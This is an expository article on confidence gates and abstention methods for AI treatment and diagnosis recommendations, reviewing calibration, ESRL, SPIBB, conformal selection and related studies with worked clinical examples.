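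These results depend only on how well C ranks the answers. Squaring every score would leave the table unchanged, because the best thresholds would be squared too. The table therefore doesn't show whether answers with a C of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Its results are also somewhat better than a clinic should expect, because they use the best threshold for the test questions, while a clinic has to choose τ in advance.

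Song and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and train a small separate classifier to estimate how likely the agent's answer is to be correct, based on a transcript of its database queries, error messages and results. They calibrate the classifier's scores before applying Chow's rule, using a curve fitted on a separate set of 2,160 questions.

The raw scores were badly overconfident. For GPT-4o-mini, 44% of the answers in the calibration set had a raw score of at least 0.9, but only 71% of those were right. A gate that used the raw scores with a threshold of 0.9 would have delivered all of these answers. On 2,101 new questions, calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.25 to between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the agent. Answers with calibrated scores between 0.7 and 0.8 were right 78% of the time.

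For GPT-4o, only three of the new questions had a calibrated score above 0.9, so the system withheld almost everything at high stakes. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one might score above 0.9 more often. But GPT-4o's mistakes were harder to detect than those of some weaker agents, whose transcripts were full of error messages. Song and colleagues warn that the signal may weaken as agents improve.

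The calibration depends on the accuracy of the labels. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether answers that didn't exactly match the reference were still correct. In a sample of 100 of these difficult cases, two human raters agreed on 93, and GPT-4o-mini matched them on 69 of those. The classifiers also have to be retrained for each new agent, and the researchers tested them on only one database.

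Both studies measured whether an agent correctly reports what a database contains, such as a laboratory value or the number of patients on a drug, but not whether its answers led to better treatment or healthier patients. For the woman with diabetes, a calibrated confidence of 0.9 could mean a 90% chance that her last HbA1c really was 8.2%, but it would not indicate whether she should take an SGLT2 inhibitor.

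A developer could try to train a treatment recommender with the Brier reward by setting z to 1 when the patient's HbA1c falls below 7%. But the records show the outcome of a recommended treatment only for patients whose doctors chose it, so the model would learn its confidence from a selected group of patients.

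## Can the gate test a recommendation against the clinician's usual choice?

A gate can rely on the claim that the recommended treatment works better than the one clinicians usually choose for similar patients. This is narrower than claiming that the treatment is right for the patient, which nobody can observe. The gate accepts the recommendation only if the records make the narrower claim likely enough. Otherwise the patient gets usual care, which also has the most data behind it.

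### Testing one recommendation

*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, ESRL, that builds this comparison into policy training. ESRL starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible models of how patients respond to treatment. It then updates the prior with the records to get a *posterior*, which gives more weight to the models that fit the records better.

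ESRL works backwards from the last time step, so that it already knows its own later decisions. For each state it does the following:

1. Draw a number of complete models from the posterior, and split them into two halves.
2. Identify the usual action, which is the one clinicians chose most often in that state.
3. In each model, calculate the Q-value of every action, assuming that ESRL's own policy makes all the later decisions.
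4. Let each model in the first half vote for its best action. The action with the most votes is the candidate.
5. In the second half, calculate the share of models in which the candidate is no better than the usual action.
6. Adopt the candidate if this share is below a limit α. Otherwise keep the usual action.

The share in step 5 estimates the probability of the *null hypothesis*

H₀: Q(s, candidate) ≤ Q(s, usual action)

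Suppose the candidate for the woman with diabetes is the SGLT2 inhibitor, and the usual action is a higher dose of metformin. ESRL draws 500 models, and the inhibitor has the higher Q-value in 230 of the 250 models in the second half. The estimated probability of H₀ is therefore 20/250 = 0.08. The gate accepts the inhibitor at α = 0.10 but defers at α = 0.05. In the terms used for other gates, the confidence score is 0.92, and an α of 0.10 corresponds to a τ of 0.90.

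The paper's prose sometimes contradicts its equations. For example, the prose states that wide posteriors lead ESRL to reject the null hypothesis (H₀) more often and keep the usual action. Under the equations, rejecting H₀ means adopting the candidate, and wide posteriors make rejection less likely.

This invented example shows how the amount of data affects the decision. Of 1,000 similar patients on the usual treatment, 60% reached their target, compared with 70% of those on a new drug. The probabilities are approximate and assume normally distributed errors.

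| Patients on the new drug | Probability that it is no better | α = 0.10 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | accept | accept |
| 50 | 0.07 | accept | defer |
| 20 | 0.17 | defer | defer |
| 5 | 0.31 | defer | defer |

With 250 models, the estimate of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.017. Drawing more models would reduce that error but, unlike recording more patients, would add no information about the drug.

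The two halves in step 1 are also not fully independent. Splitting the models keeps ESRL from choosing and testing a candidate on the same draws, but both halves come from one posterior, fitted to one group of patients. If the inhibitor did well in those patients by luck, it will tend to look good in both halves. A correct prior would allow for such luck, but a clinic that doubts the prior should repeat the test on other patients.

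The published algorithm's final policy can also include an action other than the candidate that passed the test. This can happen because the algorithm returns the policy of a single sampled model, preferably one that agrees with the majority in every state at every time step, and there may be no such model. It would be safer to use the tested candidates themselves.

### What α means

If the posterior is correct, on average fewer than 10% of the departures from usual care that ESRL accepts at α = 0.10 should be no better than the usual action. A softmax score or a margin can't support this kind of claim about selective accuracy without further calibration.

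However, the guarantee depends on the model and the prior. The theory assumes that the true model of patients was drawn from the prior. In the published reviews of *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2020) from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one referee called this assumption strong and asked what happens without it. The prior does matter less as data accumulate, as Sonabend-W and colleagues argue, but many treatments have few records.

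A prior that looks neutral can be quite harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 possible patient states, and the prior gives each a weight of one as the next state after any action. This is equivalent to adding 1,000 imaginary records to each action, spread evenly over the states. Now take a very sick patient whose usual treatment led, in 100 real records, to states with an average value of 0.30. The average value of all 1,000 states is 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

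| Action | Real records | Estimated value of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 100 | 0.57 |
| Untried treatment | 0 | 0.60 |

Both estimates have standard errors below 0.01, because the imaginary records count as evidence. The probability that the untried treatment is no better is about 0.001, so the gate would accept a treatment that nobody has ever received in that state. Giving the prior less weight would only partly solve this, because it would still predict that an untried treatment turns a very sick patient into an average one. A prior centred on the usual outcomes of similarly ill patients would be more sensible.

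Confounding by unrecorded severity can mislead the model as well, and more records would only make the posterior narrower around the wrong answer.

Even a correct α says nothing about the size of the gain. Suppose the inhibitor is better by 0.01 in 230 of the 250 models and worse by 0.20 in the other 20. The average change is

(230 × 0.01 − 20 × 0.20) / 250 = −0.007

The gate accepts the inhibitor at α = 0.10 even though usual care has the higher expected value. Sonabend-W and colleagues write that departing from usual care requires both a substantial benefit and high certainty, but with enough records the gate also accepts treatments with a tiny benefit. A clinic could use the same sampled models to calculate the average gain, then apply the rule based on expected outcomes and the loss from deferring.

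Sonabend-W and colleagues also prove a bound on ESRL's regret that holds for every α. Regret here is the total reward ESRL loses relative to an ESRL policy that knows the true model, so the bound doesn't show that ESRL improves on clinicians. The bound also grows with the number of states. For the sepsis data they used, it is more than 200 times the largest possible regret if its unspecified constant is set to 1.

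### Riverswim and sepsis

Sonabend-W and colleagues first tested ESRL on Riverswim, a toy problem with six positions along a river. Swimming left always succeeds and earns a reward of 0.005 at the far left. Swimming right can fail, but at the far right it earns 1 with probability 0.6. An episode has 20 steps, and the best policy earns about 2 on average.

The training data came from a well-trained policy that sometimes acted at random. With 200 episodes of data, ESRL performed well at different levels of randomness, while most of the methods based on Q-learning had too little data to learn a good policy. In one state, ESRL's sampled values were higher on average for swimming left, but they varied so much that the test kept the usual action, swimming right, which was optimal.

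A network trained to imitate the data also did well at every level of randomness, which is unsurprising because the policy it imitated was already good. Riverswim therefore shows that ESRL can keep good decisions, but it is a weak test of whether ESRL can find better ones.

The sepsis test used 12,991 episodes from the MIMIC-III intensive-care database, each with ten four-hour steps. Sonabend-W and colleagues grouped patients into 1,000 clusters based on 46 features. The possible actions were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the reward was based on the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure.

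ESRL hardly departed from the clinicians' usual choices, and its estimated value was no higher than theirs. It did better than four other methods: ordinary deep Q-learning, an ensemble of Q-networks, a method that stays close to recorded actions, and a network that imitated clinicians. A method that trains on random mixtures of Q-values also did better than those four, without a hypothesis test. All these values are estimates from fitted models, because no patients were treated under the learned policies.

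This result fits both a sound gate and one that adds nothing. If clinicians already make the best choice that the recorded information allows, a sound gate should nearly always defer to them. ESRL avoided the losses of the less cautious methods, but a gate that always defers would have avoided them too. Beating the imitation network is not strong evidence either, since a network that does worse than the clinicians it imitates probably imitates them poorly.

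The data may have been too sparse to find improvements. Sonabend-W and colleagues trained on 80% of the episodes, or about 104,000 steps for 25,000 combinations of state and action, which is roughly four steps per combination. For a yes-or-no outcome, suppose a new treatment works in 65% of patients and the usual one in 60%. Even if the estimates matched these rates exactly, the test would need about 250 records of the new treatment to accept it at α = 0.05. The records are unevenly distributed, so some common treatments in common states have many more than four, and Sonabend-W and colleagues show one such state in which ESRL departed from usual care at all three values of α they tried. But in most states, deferral to the usual treatment would be weak evidence about whether a better one exists.

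A simulation could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could create records in which simulated clinicians make a known mistake, vary the number of patients, and measure how often the gate corrects it. They could also report how often a gate departs from usual care in real records, and the estimated gain in those cases alone, because an average over all patients hides a useful correction that affects only a few.

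### A set of acceptable treatments

When its estimates are uncertain, a program can also show the doctor more options instead of withholding its recommendation. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) used 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, sorted patients into 200 states and considered 30 combinations of doses. They estimated uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. They drew patients at random from the records, allowing repeats, and trained the program on the resulting data set. Repeating this 100 times gave 100 estimates of each Q-value.

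The program recommends the action with the highest value and classifies each of the others. It rejects an action if its value is significantly lower than that of the recommended one, accepts it if the difference is not significant, and marks it as unobserved if clinicians never took it in that state. When the value of the recommended action is very uncertain, the program accepts more alternatives. The doctor can choose among them on other grounds, as with the near-equivalent treatments in Tang and colleagues' work.

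The program rejected 69.9% of the clinicians' recorded actions at a claimed 99% confidence, whereas ESRL barely departed from clinicians in data from the same database. The studies used different states and rewards, but the statistical test probably explains some of the difference.

Liu and colleagues compared the bootstrap estimates with a rank-sum test, which checks whether one group of numbers tends to be larger than another. Suppose the estimates average 0.60 for the recommended action and 0.56 for an alternative, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two sets vary independently, the alternative has a 29% chance of being at least as good, so it would not count as significantly worse under ESRL's rule at an α of 0.05 or 0.10. But a rank-sum test on 100 estimates of each gives a p-value of about 0.0000001, so that test would reject the alternative even after a strict correction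 for multiple tests.

With 10 bootstrap runs instead of 100, the same test would give a p-value of about 0.05. Researchers choose the number of runs, and increasing it makes the rejection more certain without adding any patients. The test shows only that the average estimates differ, which is a much weaker claim than that one treatment is better. A clinic could avoid this problem by instead using the share of bootstrap runs in which the alternative does at least as well.

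Another reason to distrust the 69.9% is that, by the program's values, the clinicians' policy was not significantly different from almost no treatment (no vasopressors and the lowest dose of fluids for every patient). Those values are therefore poor evidence that most of the clinicians' decisions were wrong. The share of rejected actions also depends on the reward, falling to 64.0% when Liu and colleagues added a reward for short-term reductions in predicted mortality.

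Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap can't detect biases in the records themselves. They also acknowledge that clinicians may have information about a patient that the program lacks, in which case they could get better results even though their policy was assigned a lower value. The same problem affects ESRL, whose usual action is the most common choice across all patients in a cluster. A doctor who gives a particular patient a different dose may have a good reason that the 46 features don't capture.

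### Returning to usual care where data are thin

*Safe policy improvement* means finding a policy that, with high probability, does at least about as well as the existing one, called the *baseline*. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a method called SPIBB. If a state and action appear together fewer than N times in the records, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability of taking that action in that state. It gives all the remaining probability to the best of the actions with enough records.

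Suppose that among 1,000 patients like the woman with diabetes, clinicians raised the metformin dose for 600, changed nothing for 300 and prescribed the SGLT2 inhibitor to 100. With N = 200, SPIBB keeps the inhibitor's probability at 10% and assigns the other 90% to whichever of the two more common options has the higher value.

SPIBB copies the clinicians' 10% probability and would give the inhibitor to a random 10% of patients. The clinicians presumably had reasons for choosing those 100 patients, so in a clinic it would make more sense to show no recommendation and leave the choice to the doctor.

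How large does N have to be? An earlier result, on which SPIBB builds, guarantees that the policy with the highest estimated value falls short of the baseline by at most ζ, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if every combination of state and action has at least

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)

records. Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and V is the largest possible return. With 1,000 states, 25 actions, V = 1, γ = 0.9 and both ζ and δ at 0.05, N is about 226 million.

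SPIBB doesn't require every combination to have N records, because it leaves the rare ones unchanged. But its guarantee has a similar formula, so a meaningful bound still needs an enormous N. Laroche and colleagues treat N as a setting to tune. In simulations repeated 100,000 times, SPIBB did better than existing methods on average and in the worst 1% of runs. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes SPIBB as a practical alternative to methods whose formal guarantees need a lot of data for each state and action.

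SPIBB also needs the probability of the baseline choosing each treatment, which doctors can't simply write down. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, cite a proof that similar guarantees hold when these probabilities are estimated from the records. But Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that SPIBB could perform much worse with estimated probabilities.

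Their own method, Decision Points RL, doesn't need those probabilities and has an explicit option to defer. It considers an action only if

- the action appears at least N times in that state, and
- its estimated value under the clinicians' policy is at least the average value of what clinicians do there.

The program recommends the best action that meets both conditions and defers if none does. With N = 100, it could recommend the inhibitor to the woman if the 100 patients who received it did better than average. Sharma and colleagues argue that this leads to a small number of changes that a clinician can review, which seems an advantage over a policy that differs from practice everywhere.

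A minimum count works differently from ESRL's α. If the inhibitor is exactly as good as usual care, its estimated value will be above average about half the time, however large N is. A larger N makes serious errors rare, but it doesn't make the recommendation much more likely to be an improvement. That is acceptable if switching to an equally good drug has no downside. If the new drug is expensive or has unfamiliar side effects, the clinic should require a minimum gain as well.

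Satija and colleagues address side effects more directly. Their method uses several rewards and requires the new policy's estimated performance to be at least as good as the baseline's on each one. For the woman, one reward could count lower HbA1c and another could count avoided infections, so a large gain on the first couldn't make up for a loss on the second. Their method also replaces the strict minimum count with a limit on the total departure from the baseline in each state, and changes to actions with few records count more toward that limit. They applied it to fluids and vasopressors in sepsis.

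### Abstaining where good policies disagree

ESRL and the counting methods need enough records in each state. Sawarni and colleagues instead pool information across patients by comparing whole policies, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. Their algorithm finds the best-performing policy and others that do nearly as well, and abstains when these policies disagree about a patient.

Suppose one good policy gives the inhibitor to patients with an HbA1c above 8.0%, and another only to those above 8.5%. They agree about a patient at 9.0% but not about the woman at 8.2%, so a final policy built from the two would abstain for her. This doesn't require estimating her individual benefit, which may be a complicated function of her characteristics.

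How much the policies disagree depends on which ones the researchers consider. If they all use only HbA1c, the good ones may all agree on a treatment for a patient whose kidney function should change the decision. Their agreement is then no evidence that the treatment suits her.

Sawarni and colleagues define regret as the value of the best policy that never abstains, minus the value of the learned policy. The latter includes the bonus b (p in their paper) that each abstention earns over a coin toss. If the probability of each treatment in the data is known, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most a constant times

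(d · log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (b · n · κ²)

where n is the number of patients, and d measures how flexible the set of policies is. κ is the minimum probability with which any patient could have received either treatment.

Ignoring the logarithm, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many patients reduce it to about a tenth. Without a bonus for abstaining, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so ten times as many patients reduce it only to about a third. Patients for whom the treatments are almost equally good are difficult because it takes a lot of data to tell which treatment is better. With a bonus, the policy can abstain for these patients and lose nothing.

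The faster rate partly reflects the assumption in Sawarni and colleagues' formula that the fallback earns the full bonus b even when the two treatments are equally good. A clinician who picks the better treatment with probability q gains (q − ½) · |Δ| over a coin toss, where Δ is the difference in expected outcomes. For q = 0.9 and a difference of 0.20, that equals a bonus of 0.08, but the gain is zero when the treatments are equally good. In that case, a clinic would need another reason to value abstention, such as leaving the choice to the patient.

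The bound is also more useful as a rate than as a numerical value. With d = 3, κ = 0.2, and b = δ = 0.05, the expression is about 10 for 1,000 patients and 0.17 for 100,000, before multiplying by the unspecified constant. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so a value of 10 is uninformative.

The result assumes no hidden confounding and needs overlap, meaning that κ is above zero. If κ falls from 0.20 to 0.02, the bound becomes 100 times as large. This problem would arise if doctors almost never gave a drug to patients with failing kidneys, and the researchers might have to exclude those patients.

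In ordinary medical records, the probabilities of treatment are also unknown. In that case, Sawarni and colleagues combine an estimate of these probabilities with a model of patients' outcomes. The extra error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so neither has to be very precise if both are reasonably good.

Their framework can also be used for safe policy improvement, by replacing each abstention with the baseline's choice. The procedure is as follows:

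1. Choose several bonuses. In the experiments these were 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20.
2. Learn a policy for each bonus from one part of the data.
3. Wherever a policy abstains, insert the baseline treatment.
4. On the rest of the data, starting with the smallest bonus, test whether the resulting policy is better than the baseline, with a correction for testing several policies.
5. Use the first policy that passes. If none passes, keep the baseline.

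Larger bonuses lead to more abstention, so the procedure tests policies that abstain less before those that abstain more. Unlike ESRL, it tests on patients whose data were not used to choose the policy. But it tests the average value of the whole policy, so a policy can pass while making some patients worse off. ESRL tests each state separately, which would detect this better if each state had enough records.

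Sawarni and colleagues, who presented the work at the 2026 AISTATS conference, tested the procedure only on synthetic data. In more than 2,000 repetitions, it chose a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. With at least 1,000 patients, it found improvements more often than the alternatives and had a larger average gain. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method, which learned one policy without abstaining and then tested it, did better. The framework also handles only two treatments at a time, so it would need to be extended to choose among the diabetic woman's three options.

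## Does a higher threshold mean fewer errors?

Every gate described so far can be made stricter, for example by raising τ or lowering α. Raising τ can't increase the number of wrong recommendations the gate accepts, because it only removes recommendations from the accepted group. But it can increase the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong. It can also increase the total number of errors, because someone else has to decide the withheld cases and may get them wrong.

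### When selective accuracy cannot fall

In a preprint from March 2026, Doku works out when a higher threshold can't lower selective accuracy. Under the *Confidence Gate Theorem*, selective accuracy never falls as τ rises if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than the cases above it. For any two scores a < b, this means

P(right | a ≤ score < b) ≤ P(right | score ≥ b)

The proof is short. Suppose a clinic raises τ from a to b. The cases that the gate accepted at a consist of the band between a and b and the cases above it. If w is the share that lies above, then

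selective accuracy at a = w · (selective accuracy at b) + (1 − w) · (accuracy in the band)

Selective accuracy at a is therefore a weighted average of the band's accuracy and the selective accuracy at b. If the band is more accurate than the cases above it, this average is higher than the selective accuracy at b, so raising τ from a to b lowers selective accuracy. Otherwise, raising τ doesn't lower it.

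Here are two invented programs with 100 recommendations in each band of scores:

| Band | Right, program 1 | Selective accuracy from this band up | Right, program 2 | Selective accuracy from this band up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 60 | 75% | 60 | 67.5% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 75 | 80% | 75 | 70% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 70 | 82.5% | 70 | 67.5% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 95 | 95% | 65 | 65% |

Program 1 meets the condition at these thresholds even though its third band is less accurate than its second, because the condition compares each band with everything above it. With program 2, a clinic that raised τ from 0.7 to 0.9 would withhold two-thirds of the recommendations it had accepted, and the remaining third would be less accurate than the original set.

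The condition is about ranking, not calibration. Score A in the earlier example meets it despite being badly overconfident. Score B also meets it, but its selective accuracy never rises because it gives everyone the same confidence.

Perfect calibration guarantees the condition, because cases below b are then right less often than b, and cases above b at least that often. A low expected calibration error doesn't guarantee it. Suppose 2% of cases get the highest score, 0.95, and only 60% of those are right. They add just 0.007 to the calibration error. But if the cases scored slightly lower are right 80% of the time, the cases selected by a threshold of 0.95 are right less often than those selected by a threshold of 0.90.

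### Hospital encounters

Doku tested the condition on 10,000 encounters from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The program assigned each encounter to one of 12 care pathways, as a step towards prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves care in advance. Its confidence score combined the top pathway's lead over the runner-up with the share of relevant features present in the record.

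Accuracy rose across all five confidence bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest, so raising the threshold lowered the error rate among the recommendations that passed it, as hoped. The last column below uses an invented assumption that human reviewers decide the withheld cases and are right 85% of the time.

| τ | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Combined accuracy with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
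| 0.4 | 23% | 64% | 80.2% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86% | 85.1% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93% | 85.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 99% | 85.1% |

With τ at 0.6, the gate saves 8% of the reviews and would prevent only about 11 errors in 10,000 encounters, compared with sending everything to the reviewers. A threshold of 0.4 would save more reviews but cause about 480 extra errors.

Raising τ from 0.8 to 0.95 improves selective accuracy by about six percentage points but increases total errors by about 12 in 10,000, because the reviewers take over about 200 encounters that the program handled better than they do. If reviews are free, the best threshold is the one where the program and the reviewers are equally likely to be right, which agrees with the cost formula.

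Reviewers probably also do better on easy cases. If they are right 95% of the time on the 800 encounters that the gate accepts at a threshold of 0.6, using the program for those encounters would add about 70 errors instead of preventing 11.

The 99% is also less certain than it looks, because 0.9% coverage leaves about 90 encounters and roughly one error. The true error rate could plausibly be 5%. As a clinic raises τ, it has fewer cases to check whether the threshold is safe.

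The overall expected calibration error was 0.032, which Doku describes as well calibrated. But 85% of the encounters scored below 0.47, so the overall error mostly reflects cases that would fall below a sensible threshold. Among encounters scored between 0.65 and 0.82, 86% of the assignments were right, so the program was underconfident in a range where a clinic might well set its threshold.

All of these accuracies concern pathway assignment, not treatment benefit. A patient in the correct pathway can still get a drug that doesn't help.

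### Film ratings that change over time

Doku found a clear failure in MovieLens 100K, a set of one-to-five-star film ratings. A model learned from earlier ratings and predicted later ones. Its confidence in a prediction was the number of earlier ratings by that user or for that film, whichever was smaller. The gate withheld the least confident predictions, and the table gives the root-mean-square error of the rest, in stars. This measures the typical error but gives extra weight to large misses.

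| Predictions withheld | Confidence from counts | Confidence from recency | Confidence from an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.023 | 1.021 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.021 | 1.017 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.028 | 1.017 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.034 | 1.017 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.035 | 1.018 | 1.001 |

With counts, the error fell at first and then rose above its starting point. The changes look small because each error is an average over all the remaining predictions. Between the 10% and 25% marks, the gate withheld some of the model's better predictions. Calculated from the table, their error was only about 0.95 stars, compared with 1.035 for the predictions the gate kept.

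Doku suggests checking a score by its rank correlation with accuracy or by looking for inversions between bands. Only the second check would have caught this failure, because the rank correlation between counts and accuracy was positive (0.043) and, with about 20,000 predictions, highly significant. A clinic should therefore plot accuracy by band before trusting a gate.

Disagreement among five models, the score in the last column, fixed most of the problem, leaving only a slight rise in error between 15% and 20%. The recency score, based on the time since the user's and the film's last ratings and how fast new ratings arrived, kept the error from rising much. Adding counts to the recency features made the results worse. In one version with counts, the error rose from 1.027 to 1.043 as the gate withheld more predictions, apparently because the misleading counts outweighed the recency features.

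Recalibrating the score on the latest block of ratings seems to have had almost no effect on the error. At 15% withheld, the error averaged 1.032 with recalibration and 1.028 without it. Almost all of that difference comes from the first of four blocks, which had no preceding block to recalibrate on. In the other three, the two versions were within 0.001 of each other. Recalibration can correct what a score of 0.8 means, but it doesn't help distinguish between two cases scored 0.8 when only one will go wrong.

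### Missing data and missing context

Doku attributes the difference between these results to two sources of uncertainty. Uncertainty is *structural* when the program has too few records of similar cases, and *contextual* when the outcome depends on something the program has no data on, such as a change in people's tastes since the training data ended.

Counting records can reveal missing data. When Doku left every rating by some users out of training, the number of ratings for each film was a good guide to which predictions to withhold. The error fell at every step, from 1.057 with no predictions withheld to 1.012 with 25% withheld. But a large number of old records may describe a situation that no longer exists, and counting them can't reveal that missing context.

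Suppose the clinic treating the woman with diabetes switches to a laboratory whose HbA1c results run half a point higher. The program has thousands of records of patients at her reading of 8.2%, so confidence based on the number of records is high. But those patients had higher blood glucose than she does, so all the program's advice for her range is now slightly wrong. An ensemble trained on the old records would probably agree on the same bad advice. Counting only the records since the switch would reveal the problem. Raising τ on the full count would mainly exclude patients with rare conditions, and the switch affects their recommendations no more than anyone else's.

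The distinction is useful, but the evidence that it explains the results is limited. In the hospital data, measures of data quantity explained 2.4% of the variation in confidence, and demographic features and admission type explained 0.7%, leaving about 97% unexplained. Doku's main evidence that missing data dominated there is the steady rise in accuracy, which is somewhat circular because the theory was meant to predict that rise. Doku also acknowledges that the evidence of failure under drift comes mostly from the film ratings.

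A poorly built score can also cause an inversion. In an early analysis of advertising data, Doku used hand-chosen weights, and customers in the low-confidence group bought more often (9.3%) than those in the middle group (6.9%). With a logistic regression on the same features, purchase rates rose with confidence, from 4.8% in the low group to 7.6% in the middle and 14.5% in the high group.

### Setting the cutoff from an error budget

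So far the clinic has chosen a threshold and then measured the errors. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) presents a method that finds the threshold after the user chooses what share of the accepted cases may be wrong. The method works with any confidence score, including a badly calibrated one.

It needs a set of n *calibration cases*, which the program didn't learn from and for which the clinic knows whether the recommendation was right. In the version that Jin and Candès recommend for yes-or-no outcomes, each new case gets a *conformal p-value*:

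p = (1 + number of calibration errors at least as confident as the new case) / (n + 1)

If there are 99 calibration cases, and the program was wrong with at least this much confidence in three of them, the p-value is 4/100 = 0.04.

The p-value guarantees that at most 4% of all new cases will have both a wrong recommendation and a p-value of 0.04 or less. The chance that this new recommendation is wrong could be much higher than 4%. For example, if only four of the 99 calibration cases had such high confidence, then three of those four were wrong.

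A second step turns this into a limit on the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted cases that are wrong. Suppose the clinic has 50 new patients and wants a false discovery rate of at most 10%. For each possible cutoff on the p-value, it can calculate the maximum expected number of errors and divide by the number of patients who would pass.

| Cutoff on p | Patients who pass | Most errors to expect (50 × cutoff) | Share of those who pass |
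|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.02 | 14 | 1.0 | 7% |
| 0.04 | 22 | 2.0 | 9% |
| 0.07 | 27 | 3.5 | 13% |

If the other 23 patients have p-values above 0.10, the method accepts the 22 patients with p-values up to 0.04. This method is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once. For the gate, this means setting τ to the lowest confidence among those 22 patients.

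A patient's recommendation therefore depends on who else is in the batch, which a doctor may find hard to explain to the patient. If only 15 of the 50 patients had p-values of 0.04 or less, the share would be 13%, and someone at 0.04 would get no recommendation.

The budget is also an average over many batches, so a particular batch can exceed it. A stricter rule limits the chance of even one wrong acceptance by requiring p to be at most the budget divided by the number of patients. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) recommends this stricter kind of rule for risk-sensitive uses such as diagnosing disease, and false-discovery control for exploratory screening such as drug discovery. With 50 patients and a 10% budget, p would have to be 0.002 or less. The smallest p-value that 99 calibration cases can produce is 0.01, so the gate would accept nobody until the clinic had at least 499 calibration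 cases.

An overall error limit can also hide a high error rate in a subgroup. If 50 of 1,000 accepted recommendations are wrong, the error rate is 5%, even if 20 of those errors are among the 40 patients with kidney disease. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) found something similar in a collection of skin-lesion images. Its method could certify a 5% error limit for the whole collection, but the data did not support that limit for squamous cell carcinoma.

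### Why ordinary conformal prediction is not enough

*Conformal prediction*, the older method behind these p-values, gives each case a set of possible answers. At a setting of 90%, the sets contain the true answer in at least 90% of all cases. That rate may not hold among the cases accepted by a gate that requires the set to contain only one answer.

Jin and Candès tried this on a drug-discovery data set in which 3% of the molecules were active against HIV. With the 90% setting, about 80% of the molecules the method singled out as active were inactive. Even with the 99% setting, more than 35% were inactive. The error rate across all the molecules was still within the promised limit. For example, suppose the method singles out 100 of 1,000 molecules and 80 of those are inactive. If the sets for the other 900 contain both answers, only 8% of all the sets are wrong, but all the errors are among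 the molecules a chemist would go on to test.

A treatment gate has the same problem whenever the recommendations it withholds are mostly right and the ones it accepts are less reliable. The limit on errors has to apply to the accepted recommendations.

### Error budgets for diagnosis

*Act or Defer* (Jin, Moon and Zitnik, 2026) applies conformal selection to medical images with a method called StratCP. The method accepts predictions while keeping their error rate within a chosen limit, and defers the other patients to a doctor with a set of possible answers for each. Deferred patients tend to be harder cases, so StratCP calibrates these sets only on earlier patients it would also have deferred. At a setting of 95%, the sets contain the true answer for at least 95% of deferred patients.

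The researchers tested it with a budget of 5%:

| Task | What counts as an error | StratCP | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 eye conditions, from retinal images | Wrong diagnosis | 4.8% wrong; 119.2 patients accepted on average | Standard conformal prediction: 4.0% wrong; 97.5 accepted |
| IDH mutation in brain tumours, from tissue slides | Reporting a mutation that isn't there | 4.6% wrong | Standard conformal prediction: 9.6% wrong |
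| Survival with diffuse glioma, a brain cancer | Predicting survival of at least 18 months for a patient who dies sooner | 4.6% wrong; 36.6 accepted | Threshold on the model's top prediction: 22.3% wrong |

Standard conformal prediction stayed within the budget on the eye conditions, so the advantage there is about 22 more accepted patients, roughly 20 of them correctly diagnosed. It went well over the budget on the mutation task, and on survival it was so conservative that it accepted only 2.1 patients on average.

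These definitions of an error make sense because they can be checked with a laboratory test for the mutation or by following the patient. But the budget counts all errors equally, even though a wrong mutation result could change a patient's cancer care and confusing two eye conditions that need the same treatment does little harm. The false discovery rate also leaves out patients with the mutation whom the gate defers, so it doesn't measure how many useful diagnoses the system misses.

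A version of *Act or Defer* for models trained on health records covers length of stay, new diagnoses such as pancreatic cancer, and laboratory results. Every target is a fact that later appears in the record, and none of the tasks is to decide which treatment the patient should get.

### An error budget for sepsis doses

*SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal selection to treatment recommendations. Its model uses the measurements and clinical notes of patients with sepsis to recommend one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for the next four hours. The study used data from 3,545 patients in MIMIC-III and 23,236 in MIMIC-IV.

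Shen and colleagues assume that the recorded doses are reliable for patients who survived but doubtful for those who died. They therefore train two networks:

1. The first network learns to predict the doctors' next dose from all the patients.
2. The second refines those predictions using only the survivors.
3. The difference between the two networks' probabilities, p and p′, gives an uncertainty score: κ = Σ p · ln(p / p′).
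4. The method treats a recommendation as unreliable if κ is at least c, a cutoff that the user chooses.
5. Conformal selection limits the share of unreliable recommendations among the accepted ones to α.

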